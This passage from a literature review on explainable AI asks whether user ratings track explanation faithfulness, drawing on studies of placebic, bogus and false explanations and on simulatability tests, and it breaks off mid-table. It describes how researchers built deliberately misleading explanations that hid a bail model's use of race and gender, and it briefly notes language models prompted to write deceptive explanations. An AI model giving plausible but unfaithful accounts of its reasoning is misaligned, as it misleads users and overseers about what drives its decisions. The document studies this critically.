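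Unfaithful explanations sometimes look odd. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) found that highlighting random words as the reasons for flagging a tweet lowered trust in a medium-accuracy classifier, while highlighting the words it had used did not. Trust tracked faithfulness in that case, perhaps because random words are strange reasons for calling a tweet offensive. But the same paper cites earlier work in which people could not make sense of high-fidelity explanations, and users would presumably distrust those too.

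Readers may be unable to tell how a language model reached its answer even when they can read the step-by-step text that some models write before answering. This text is the best candidate for an explanation that shows the computation openly enough to check. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could tell which sentences in such a text influenced a later one. They deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they concluded that the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions about the results and were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

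In one example, the model was working out how far a man runs in a week and wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. The sentence that influenced this step was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although the more natural guess is an earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres. The model probably didn't need the restatement because it could still use the original question. The test is hard, and a sentence can change what the model writes next without changing its final answer. Still, these were simple maths problems that the participants could solve themselves, so people are unlikely to do much better with harder ones.

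### Early statements of the worry

Papenmeier and colleagues credit Zachary Lipton with pointing out in 2016, soon after XAI became popular, that a post-hoc explanation may be unfaithful no matter how plausible it seems.

Herman went further in 2017 and argued that evaluation by users could make explanations worse. People understand a model better and trust it more when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, then past some point an explanation scores higher by matching the user's mistake, even as it becomes less faithful. Herman expected the effect to build up across the field, because researchers publish and then imitate the methods that score best. This was a position paper, so it gave a reason to expect the problem but included no experiment to measure it.

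Herman's first remedy was to separate the two jobs. Researchers would build the most faithful explanation that the format allows and check it without users, then simplify it for the reader as a second step. The other remedy was to put the user's expectations into the formula that selects the explanation, as an explicit cost:

$$C_{user} \sum_i \left(y_{user}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)\right)^2.$$

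Here $y_{user}$ is the decision the user expects for applicant $i$, $\hat{y}_{expl}$ is the decision the explanation implies, and $C_{user}$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user trusts her own judgement over the explanation.

Suppose that in the loan example a rejection counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and the user expects the bank to reject everyone under £25,000. Each disagreement between an explanation and the first bank's model adds 1 to the explanation's penalty, and each disagreement with the user's expectation adds $C_{user}$. The postcode rule never disagrees with the model but disagrees with the user 60 times, so its penalty is $60\,C_{user}$. The income rule's penalty is 60, all from disagreeing with the model. The postcode rule therefore has the lower penalty unless $C_{user}$ is 1, when the two tie. Picking explanations by their ratings alone would in effect ignore disagreements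 with the model, and the income rule would then have the lower penalty whenever $C_{user}$ was above zero.

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) repeat Herman's warning that human evaluation is biased towards simple descriptions. They contrast interpretability, which means people can understand the description, with completeness, which means it describes the system's operation accurately and lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The paper's definition of completeness is close to faithfulness. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to simplify a description to increase trust if users can't understand the limits of the simplification, and worse to optimise it to hide undesirable features of the system. The first bank's income letter would hide such features, whether or not anyone intended it to.

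Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise researchers to state whether they are evaluating plausibility or faithfulness, and to keep people's judgements of an explanation's quality out of the evaluation of faithfulness. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They also advise against comparing a model's explanations with ones written by people, since those reflect what the model should do. They are especially concerned about cases such as a judge seeing a prediction of reoffending and believing the reason given for it, where a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

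They extend the warning to studies that measure how well people perform with the system. A tool could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, follow the model more often when it was right, and make better decisions. The tool would be useful, but its highlights would not be based on what the model had relied on.

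The recommendation to exclude people's judgements of quality seems right, but the argument that people can't judge faithfulness is too strong. A loan officer who changes one postcode can refute the income explanation without understanding the rest of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list forward simulation by human participants among the existing approaches to faithfulness. But people can't judge faithfulness just by reading the explanation. Excluding their opinions still leaves researchers without a perfect measure, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

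### Leaving causes out and naming false ones

People's preferences about explanations make ratings harder to interpret. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 social science publications and found that people rarely want the full cause of an event. They want one or two causes, selected to answer a contrastive question ("why this rather than that?"). For example, people attribute the Challenger space shuttle explosion to faulty seals rather than oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. Oxygen is present at every launch, so it doesn't explain why this shuttle exploded when others didn't.

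People also prefer explanations with fewer causes. In one experiment in Miller's review, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and had both mononucleosis and a stomach virus. This preference could be sensible, since three separate causes are usually less likely than one. So the psychologist Tania Lombrozo ran a similar experiment in which she told some participants how common each disease was, and made the combination more likely than the single disease. The preference for the single disease weakened but didn't disappear.

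An explanation that leaves out causes isn't necessarily unfaithful. *Explainable AI* (2017) notes that someone can fully answer a contrastive question (why one thing happened rather than another) without knowing all the causes, because only the difference between the two cases matters. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) acknowledges that philosophers still disagree about how much the contrastive theory adds to older accounts, but the practical point doesn't depend on that debate.

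Suppose a third bank's model adds up risk points and rejects anyone with 50 or more. The applicant has 95 points. The table shows what would happen if the model left out each factor in turn.

| Reason the bank could give | Points it added | Total without it | Decision without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 60 | 35 | Accept |
| Income | 25 | 70 | Reject |
| Existing debts | 10 | 85 | Reject |
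| Recent credit applications | 0 | 95 | Reject |

A letter that gave only her postcode would leave out two things that counted against her, but it would correctly answer why the bank rejected her rather than accepting her. A letter about recent credit applications would be false, because the model doesn't use them. Everything in the income letter is true, but its choice of factor is misleading. Income did add points, but the bank would have rejected her without them, so income is the wrong answer to her question.

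*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes a useful pair of terms from the computer scientist Todd Kulesza: soundness is "nothing but the truth" and completeness is "the whole truth". The postcode letter is sound but incomplete, while the letter about credit applications is unsound. (Completeness here means naming all the causes, which differs from both Gilpin and colleagues' use of the word and the condition on attribution scores described earlier.)

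On the satisfaction scale, the applicant rates whether an explanation has enough detail and seems complete, but she has no list of the model's factors to compare it with. She can judge only whether the reason seems sufficient to explain a rejection, and "too many credit applications" probably does. Both letters give one reason in one sentence, so both benefit from the preference for simplicity and may lose the same marks for detail. A letter can omit something true or include something false and still score high for completeness, and a low score doesn't show which of the two it did.

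Kulesza's experiment suggests that users sometimes respond to unsoundness in an explanation. He and his colleagues gave people song recommendations based on their listening history, with explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. According to Miller's account, complete but unsound explanations improved people's understanding of the system more than sound but incomplete ones did, but they reduced trust. The participants knew their own taste in music, which may have helped them notice the unsoundness. They liked the sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification, so they didn't simply favour the explanation with the fewest causes.

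Defenders of short explanations can reply that an explanation also fails if nobody can absorb it. Gilpin and colleagues point out that one can always explain a neural network perfectly by listing all its parameters and operations. For ResNet, a common image classifier, the list would include about 50 million parameters and, for a single picture, about 10 billion operations. Even moderately long explanations can be hard to use. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* cites an experiment on house prices in which longer explanations made it harder for people to predict the model accurately.

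The reply is correct, and ratings may be reasonable evidence that an explanation is too long or confusing. But the reply justifies only leaving things out, not saying false things. A false reason can be as easy to absorb as the true one, as with "your postcode" and "your income". Omission and falsehood become hard to separate when a model is so complicated that any short rule will sometimes give the wrong reason. Gilpin and colleagues suggest letting users ask for more detailed versions, and judging explanation methods at every level of detail from the simplest description to the most complete. Researchers could then compare the faithfulness of explanations of the same length, so that a preference for brevity doesn't decide the result.

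## Do people rate empty or false explanations as highly as accurate ones?

Researchers have tested two kinds of bad explanation on people, and the results are easy to confuse. Empty explanations test whether ratings depend on content, while false ones test whether they depend on truth. If the bank's placebic letter, which says only that the application did not meet the criteria, scored as well as the letter about the postcode, readers would be rewarding the mere presence of a reason. The income letter has plenty of content and would probably score much higher than the placebic letter, but it would still be wrong about the model.

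### Empty reasons

The idea of a placebic, or empty, explanation comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to software. Langer's team asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, that the researcher was in a rush, or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. The experiment measured compliance with a stranger's small request, so it doesn't show how people would rate a computer's explanation.

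Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people with IT backgrounds to use a nutrition app to plan a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as a request for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the algorithm would use the mother's age, weight and height to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake, and also saw the system's certainty level for its recommendation.

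Afterwards, participants rated statements about trust and understanding from 1 to 5. The group given placebic explanations had a median rating of 4 on all eight statements that the researchers compared across groups. The group given informative explanations also had a median of 4 on six of these statements. Its median was 5 on the other two, which were about trusting the algorithm's recommendations and whether the explanations had made the algorithm more understandable. The group given no explanations had a median of 3 on four of the five trust statements.

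The individual answers differed more between the two groups than the medians did. Six of the ten people given informative explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with three of the ten given placebic ones. Both this gap and the close medians could easily be due to chance, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small.

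Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. The no-explanation and placebic groups had 20 people between them, and if the placebic text had made no difference, all four salad-eaters would have ended up in the same group about 9% of the time. The placebic text also did more than give an empty reason. It told users that the recommended meal would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it, and the four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

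The app was a mock-up with the recommendations built in, so neither version described a real algorithm. The "real" explanations were informative, but there was no model for them to be faithful to, so the study is only about the content of explanations.

### Chess puzzles and pension ages

Later studies also tested what people had learned. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had online workers practise chess puzzles with a program that recommended the right move after a mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw a placebic explanation, for example that the move was the most advantageous. A third saw what the researchers call an actionable explanation, which gave new information the player could use again, for example that the same move used a pawn to attack the king and rook at once.

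The players then solved puzzles without help, scoring higher if they worked faster and made fewer mistakes. The average score was 0.129 after actionable explanations, 0.102 after placebic ones and 0.110 after none. Only the difference between actionable and placebic explanations was significant. Among the 96 people who answered the survey, the three groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their satisfaction with the practice, their satisfaction with the program or how much its explanations had helped.

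The ratings didn't change with the content of the explanation or with whether there was an explanation at all. A questionnaire that measured nothing would have given the same result, so this isn't strong evidence that ratings don't respond to content. Shymanski and colleagues had expected placebic explanations to be more satisfying than none, and suggest that the effect was missing because the interface blurred the rest of the screen whenever an explanation appeared. They also excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts, mostly to remove unfinished or careless ones, so the performance result depends partly on that choice.

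The same team's larger study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), was about US Social Security pensions, which people can start claiming later in return for higher monthly payments. The 189 participants, in three groups of 63, had to choose the best claiming age for each of a series of invented people, first with feedback and then in a test. A typical placebic explanation was that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person in the long run. The actionable version was that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to get higher monthly payments.

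| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In the test, the actionable group was clearly more accurate than the placebic group. It was also more accurate than the group without explanations, but not significantly (p = 0.07), although it earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy.

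The main result is that people were equally satisfied with the placebic and actionable agents. A non-significant difference would have been weak evidence for this, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. Shymanski and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen size, here half a point on a seven-point scale. The data narrowly ruled out a difference that large in satisfaction with the agent (p = 0.048).

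But "satisfaction with the agent" was the average rating of three statements, and only one mentioned explanations. The other two were about enjoying the agent and the collaboration. People can enjoy working with an agent that teaches them nothing, so this result is less surprising than the headline makes it sound.

The ratings of explanatory power are more relevant, because people rated whether the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios and given them useful insight. The actionable group's ratings were 0.3 standard deviations higher, but the results neither confirm a difference nor rule out one larger than half a point. People may therefore have noticed that the actionable explanations were more informative.

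The study also did not find a placebo effect. People who received placebic explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who received no explanation (p = 0.61).

People who made smaller errors in the test gave higher ratings for explanatory power (r = −0.32), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). Shymanski and colleagues take this to mean that people rate explanations by how well they themselves did. That seems likely, because participants saw their errors after each scenario and filled in the questionnaire last. Someone who had just done well could easily credit the explanations, whether or not the explanations had helped.

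### Students who noticed

The best evidence against the placebo effect comes from a school study, *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, in which Ooge, Kato and Verbert gave 37 adolescents a website called Wiski that recommended mathematics exercises. Wiski had a working algorithm that matched exercises to each student's level and used similar students' results to estimate how many attempts the student would need. The real explanation described this and included a chart of how many attempts other students had needed. The placebo explanation was that the exercise "is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated".

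In a study by Ooge and colleagues, the real explanation scored higher than a placebic (meaningless) one on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.013), and the placebic explanation scored no higher than having no explanation. Ooge and colleagues write that most of the students noticed the placebic explanations were meaningless. One student complained that the website only said the algorithm had calculated the result, but another took the same sentence as a reason to trust the algorithm.

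This is fairly weak evidence that trust ratings respond to content. The combined measure included a question about transparency, and an explanation that describes the algorithm would be expected to score higher on that question than one that doesn't. A single question about trust in the recommendations showed no significant difference. The researchers also compared many measures across groups of only 12 or 13 students, so a few low p-values were likely by chance.

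The placebic explanations may still have affected behaviour. Students who saw them accepted more of the recommended exercises than students who saw no explanation (p = 0.039). This result is closer to that of Langer's photocopier study, which also measured what people did.

The effect is hard to reproduce, perhaps partly because people expect different things from software than from other people. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Bingjie Liu in which placebic explanations increased trust when readers thought a person had provided them, but not when they thought a machine had.

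### What a placebic control group is for

Eiband and colleagues' most useful contribution is probably their proposal to include a placebic explanation as a control condition, much as a drug trial includes a sugar pill. Most studies compare an explanation with no explanation, which mixes the effect of receiving any reason with the effect of what the reason contains. A placebic group separates them:

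$$R_{real} - R_{none} = (R_{placebic} - R_{none}) + (R_{real} - R_{placebic}).$$

Here $R$ is a group's average result, such as a trust rating. The first bracket is the effect of receiving any reason at all, and the second is the effect of its content. The same equation works for performance. In the Social Security test, actionable explanations reduced the average error by 0.35 years compared with no explanation. Placebic explanations raised it by 0.18 years, although that could be due to chance. The effect of the actionable explanations' content was therefore a reduction of 0.53 years, measured against the placebic ones.

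Suppose a new explanation method raised average trust from 3.0 to 4.0, and a placebic sentence raised it to 3.9. Researchers could then credit the explanation's content with only a tenth of a point, but without the placebic group they might have credited their method with the whole increase.

An explanation that people rate higher than the placebic control may still be unfaithful, since they would probably rate the false income letter higher too. To detect unfaithfulness, an experiment also needs a group that receives a false explanation as detailed as the true one. Shymanski and colleagues similarly treat false and random explanations as a separate category, but consider them generally unsuitable as a baseline.

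Researchers disagree about whether real products should ever use placebic explanations. Eiband and colleagues suggest that products could show them as placeholders until the system has enough information for a real explanation, but they worry that companies could use them to deceive people. Ooge and colleagues advise against placeholders because the group that saw placebic explanations in their study gave the website the lowest median rating for integrity, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

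### False explanations that people trusted

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether people would trust a model more after reading a false account of it than after reading a true one. Their model used if-then rules to decide whether a defendant would be risky to release on bail, and it took race and gender into account. One rule classed African American men who did not pay rent as risky. Because the rules were readable, the researchers could show people exactly how the model worked.

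To produce the false account, they adapted an existing method for explaining black boxes. The original method searches through possible if-then rules for a set that is short, clear and usually agrees with the model's outputs. They made two changes:

- They removed every candidate rule that mentioned race or gender.
- They added a bonus for each feature that users would want the model to consider, such as previous time in jail or a previous failure to appear in court.

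The program did not examine the model's internal workings, so its rules could match the model's decisions while giving the wrong reasons, as the income rule did in the loan example.

People with expertise in law and criminal justice then said whether they trusted the model. They were 9.8 times more likely to trust it after seeing the misleading explanation than after seeing the model's actual rules. If 9.8 is the ratio between two percentages, at most about 10% of those who saw the actual rules trusted the model, because the higher percentage can't exceed 100%.

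This is the clearest case of people trusting a false explanation more than a true one. But only the true explanation revealed that the model used race and gender, and according to Lakkaraju and Bastani, this drove people's trust. An accurate explanation of a model that ignored race might have scored as well as the false one. The experiment therefore shows that readers prefer acceptable reasons strongly enough to trust a false explanation over a true one, but not how they would choose between a true and a false explanation that looked equally acceptable.

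In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) had 162 people judge whether someone was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. A supposedly intelligent system then gave its own prediction. Its predictions were random, and the researchers selected cases so that exactly half of them were right.

Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation, for example that 86% of people with similar values for the "most influential features" were at low risk too. The percentage came from real data, but no feature had influenced the prediction. When fewer than 60% of similar cases supported the prediction, the program replaced the percentage with a list of features that would supposedly have reversed the prediction if they had been different. Readers therefore never saw the low percentages that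 would have made them suspicious. This is close to the cosmetic fix that Dodge and Burnett had suggested as a deliberately bad idea.

People who saw these explanations had 2.7 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating. When their own answer differed from the system's, they also had about twice the odds of switching to the system's answer, although the uncertainty was large (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). A false explanation can therefore produce more trust than no explanation. Sadeghi and colleagues had no group that saw a true explanation. The only true one would have been that the system was guessing, which seems unlikely to have raised trust.

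Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) got weaker results with a similar design in *My, my, how can I resist you?* They asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants then saw an AI's predictions, which the researchers had set up to be right half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which are plausible but have no connection to how the system works. To make them, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to explain why it pointed to a win or a loss. (Other researchers have since had language models write deceptive explanations on purpose.)

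One explanation described a line about thinking it was already too late as showing "determination and perseverance". It also included praise for the singer's emotional delivery, although participants had been told that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. No participant pointed out that the explanations used information the AI couldn't have had. Of the 23 people who commented on plausibility, only two said the explanations were implausible. However, five thought the AI didn't have enough information to predict well, and one noticed that some explanations contradicted each other.

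On a scale from −2 to 2, median trust was −0.22 among people who saw bogus explanations and −0.55 among those who saw none, but only 31 people answered that questionnaire. However, fewer people with explanations changed at least one answer to match the AI (seven, compared with ten without), and those with explanations were more sceptical that the AI could pick the next Eurovision winner. None of these differences was significant. Most participants kept their first answers, so the study had little chance of detecting whether the explanations persuaded anyone.

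### Odd explanations that people marked down

People don't accept every explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) asked 60 students to review a system that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. Some students saw red boxes around sensible parts of the animal, such as its eyes, ears and paws. Others saw boxes around the background or vague patches of fur, and a third group saw no boxes. The system was right on either 95% or 70% of the 40 pictures, and the students could easily see when it was wrong.

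Students rated the odd boxes as much worse explanations than the sensible ones, and those who saw odd boxes also thought the system was less accurate. After the review, students predicted whether the system would label each of 50 new pictures correctly. Those who had seen odd boxes expected significantly more mistakes than either of the other groups, although the system had performed equally well for all three. Sensible boxes didn't raise perceived accuracy compared with no boxes.

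Ooge and colleagues describe the odd boxes as placebo explanations and conclude that the study conflicts with Eiband and colleagues' results. But a box around some grass has content, because it implies something specific and surprising, that the system recognised a dog from the lawn. That gave students a good reason to doubt the system, whereas a sentence about what the algorithm calculated gives them none.

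The ratings couldn't have tracked faithfulness, because there was no model. The researchers drew both kinds of box by hand, after checking with 14 other people that the sensible ones looked convincing and the odd ones didn't. The sensible boxes got good ratings even though they were as invented as the odd ones. Nourani and colleagues point out that a real classifier might rely on background grass, in which case the odd boxes would be the accurate ones. The accurate boxes would then have received the lower ratings.

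Papenmeier and colleagues used a working classifier in their study of offensive tweets and found that highlighting random words reduced trust. Faithful explanations didn't make users trust a bad classifier, and accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. People who see enough examples seem to notice when a system is often wrong, which is somewhat reassuring. But this helps less when outputs are hard to check, as they are for a loan applicant who sees only her own rejection.

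### Telling people how faithful an explanation is

One study appears to show that laypeople can respond to faithfulness itself. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. They concluded that laypeople based their trust on how faithful an explanation was, while experts based theirs on whether it matched what they already knew.

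The researchers gave participants a faithfulness score for each explanation, so participants didn't have to detect faithfulness themselves. Each explanation combined a highlighted image with this "F-score", which ranged from 0 to 1, and the researchers explained how to read it. The score is meant to be the proportion of slightly altered inputs on which the explanation's simple model gives the same or nearly the same output as the black box. In this study, the researchers made up both the highlights and the scores, which were either extremely low, such as 0.05, or extremely high, such as 0.95. They told all participants that every model was 97% accurate.

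One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The highlights marked either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one, and participants rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much the average rating rose when only one of two factors changed.

| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights move to the relevant area, high F-score | 1.81 | 0.23 |
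| Highlights move to the relevant area, low F-score | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| F-score goes from low to high, relevant area | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| F-score goes from low to high, irrelevant area | 0.11 | 0.09 |

There is strong evidence that doctors cared a lot about whether the highlights were in the right place, even when the F-score indicated that the highlights didn't describe the model. One doctor said the heatmap mattered more than any F-score.

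The evidence about laypeople is much weaker. The students barely responded to the F-score, and when the highlights looked right, the doctors responded to it more than the students did. None of the F-score differences in the table was significant after correction for the number of tests. The only significant result for laypeople came from a different task, in which the doctors were the laypeople. They had to judge models that told male from female butterflies, without being taught the difference, and a high F-score raised their ratings by 0.80 when the highlights were in the wrong place. (The paper gives its corrected threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by its 36 tests is about 0.0014, and the results it marks as significant fit the second number.)

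The study suggests that faithfulness scores could be useful in practice, since at least some people take them into account. But someone must first examine the model to calculate them.

### What separates the studies

The most important difference between the studies seems to be whether the bad explanation looked bad. The table lists the studies that compared a worse explanation with a better one without giving participants a faithfulness score.

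| Study | The worse explanation | Did it look bad? | Did it get lower ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | An empty reason in a nutrition app | Not obviously | Hardly |
| Shymanski and colleagues, chess | A statement that the move was best | Not obviously | No significant difference |
| Shymanski and colleagues, Social Security | A restatement of known facts | Not obviously | Not for satisfaction with the agent; unclear for explanatory power |
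| Ooge and colleagues | "The algorithm calculated it" | Yes, to most students | Yes on the combined measure, no on a single trust question |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | False rules that left out race and gender | No, it looked better than the truth | No, trust was much higher |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Random words as reasons | Yes | Yes, for a medium-accuracy classifier |
| Nourani and colleagues | Boxes around backgrounds and vague fur | Yes | Yes |

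Only two studies, one by Lakkaraju and Bastani and one by Papenmeier and colleagues, compared a true explanation of a working model with a false one. People rated the false explanation higher in the bail study, where the truth was objectionable, and lower in the tweet study, where the false explanation was strange. These results are consistent with ratings that follow plausibility. If ratings followed faithfulness, the true explanation should have been rated higher both times. Two studies can't settle the matter, but the doctors in Han and colleagues' study also favored plausibility when it varied separately from faithfulness.

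Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from false explanations. The bail study used experts and produced the largest effect in favour of a false explanation. Experts may be better at spotting a strange explanation, but Haufe and colleagues warned that they may also accept a false one that matches their training or reject a true one that doesn't.

Sadeghi and colleagues propose that it also matters how easily people can tell whether the system's output is correct. They expect explanations to matter more when this is hard, because people then have little else to judge by. That could explain why invented reasons increased trust in predictions about strokes and drinking water. It fits less well with the cats-and-dogs study, where students could check every answer and the odd boxes still made them underestimate the system. Testing the idea would require a study that varies how hard the output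 is to check and keeps the explanations the same.

How the stakes affect these ratings is mostly guesswork, because none of the software studies changed the stakes while keeping everything else the same. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Langer's team thought people would consider a reason's content carefully only if something prompted them to, and found that people accepted less informative reasons when the inconvenience was smaller. Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk app and suggested studying medical systems next. Participants in the bail and stroke studies faced no serious consequences if they trusted the wrong system, even though the subjects were serious.

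Sample size explains some of the disagreement about empty explanations. With ten people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. With 63 per group, as in the Social Security study, the minimum is about 0.5. The small studies could easily have missed moderate effects in either direction, so I put little weight on whether any one of them found that placebic explanations matched real ones.

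The main gap is a comparison between true and false explanations that look equally plausible, which a larger version of the same experiments wouldn't provide. Spillner and colleagues planned to make this comparison next, and researchers who degrade heatmaps in stages have come closer to it.

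## Do people who feel they understand a model predict it better?

Degrading a heatmap in stages is most informative if researchers also measure what people learned from it. They usually measure simulatability, or how well people can predict the model's outputs, which they can then compare with how well people feel they understand the model. Whether a prediction is correct depends on the model, so two banks that sent out identical explanations could get very different prediction scores. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) connects such tests to the practical aim of knowing when a model is likely to be right and where it may be biased.

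### How the tests work

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal ran the forward test in four steps:

1. Participants study 16 inputs, each with the correct answer and the model's output, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They go back to the original 16 inputs, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

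Step 2 gives the baseline, and the change between steps 2 and 4 estimates how much the explanations helped. (A second look at the same 16 examples could also help a little.)

The counterfactual test also has two rounds. Participants predict the output for an altered version of each input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

A counterfactual test would quickly expose the false loan explanation. It could use applicants who live in the rejected district and earn under £25,000, and change either the postcode or the income in each question.

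| Change to the application | The model's decision | Prediction after the income letter | Prediction after the postcode letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode outside the district, same income | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Income of £60,000, same postcode | Reject | Accept | Reject |

A loan officer who believed the income letter would get every question wrong, although she would score 94% in a forward test on ordinary applicants. An officer with no explanation who guessed would get about half right. The false letter is therefore worse than nothing, which only a comparison with the baseline can show. Researchers call the difference the simulatability gain. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides it by the largest gain that was possible:

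$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{with} - A_{without}}{1 - A_{without}}.$$

$A$ is the proportion of correct predictions with or without the explanation. The postcode letter scores (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1, and the income letter scores (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

### Five explanation methods, 32 students

Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Half of the model outputs in the test were wrong, so participants could not succeed by working out the right answer and assuming the model would give it.

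The study tested five kinds of explanation. LIME scored features by importance. Anchor gave a short rule under which the model nearly always produces the same output. The decision boundary method showed a series of edits that would reverse the output. The prototype method showed the most similar case the model had learned. A composite explanation combined all four. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did".

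| Method | Change in accuracy, reviews (points) | Average rating, reviews | Change in accuracy, census (points) | Average rating, census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 | +11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

The only significant change in the table is LIME's improvement on the census records. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the prototype method also produced a significant change, raising accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. Two of the 20 overlapping comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Most estimates had margins of error of around 10 points, so the study could have missed improvements from several of the other methods.

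The composite explanation had the second-highest rating on the census records but hardly changed accuracy. LIME had the highest rating there and also helped the most, so the averages don't show that ratings are useless.

Hase and Bansal also checked whether participants predicted better after explanations they had rated highly. For the reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval). The range for the census records was almost the same. Hase and Bansal say this doesn't show that there is no relationship, although it is the basis for the common claim that ratings don't predict how helpful an explanation is. If the change were +5.2 points for each step in rating, an explanation rated 6 would go with about ten more correct predictions in every hundred than one rated 4, which would make ratings quite useful.

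An explanation can be right and still not help people predict a model's output on a new input. In one of the study's examples, the model rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", and there were two other changes. The rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it doesn't indicate how the model would rate the altered review. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for the altered review were correct after participants had seen explanations.

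*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a 2018 experiment in which highlighting parts of a picture also did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about it.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Written explanations can raise prediction scores without revealing how the model works. Suppose a forward test shows officers an application together with the bank's letter about it. Even a placebic letter would let every officer "predict" the rejection, because the letter gives away the output. This problem is called label leakage. Hase and Bansal avoided it by testing people on inputs that had no explanations of their own.

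Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score for cases in which the observer does see the explanation of the output she is predicting. They first check whether an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and take a plain average of the two:

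$$\mathrm{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\left(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\right), \qquad \mathrm{LAS} = \frac{\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1}{2}.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i]$ equals 1 if the observer correctly predicts the output $\hat{y}_i$ from the input $x_i$ and the explanation $\hat{e}_i$, and 0 if not. The second term is defined the same way, except that the observer predicts from the input alone. The label $k_i$ is 1 if the explanation leaks and 0 if not, and $n_k$ is the number of explanations in each group.

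Suppose an observer predicts 100 loan decisions, with these results:

| Explanations | Number | Correct from the application alone | Correct with the explanation too | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
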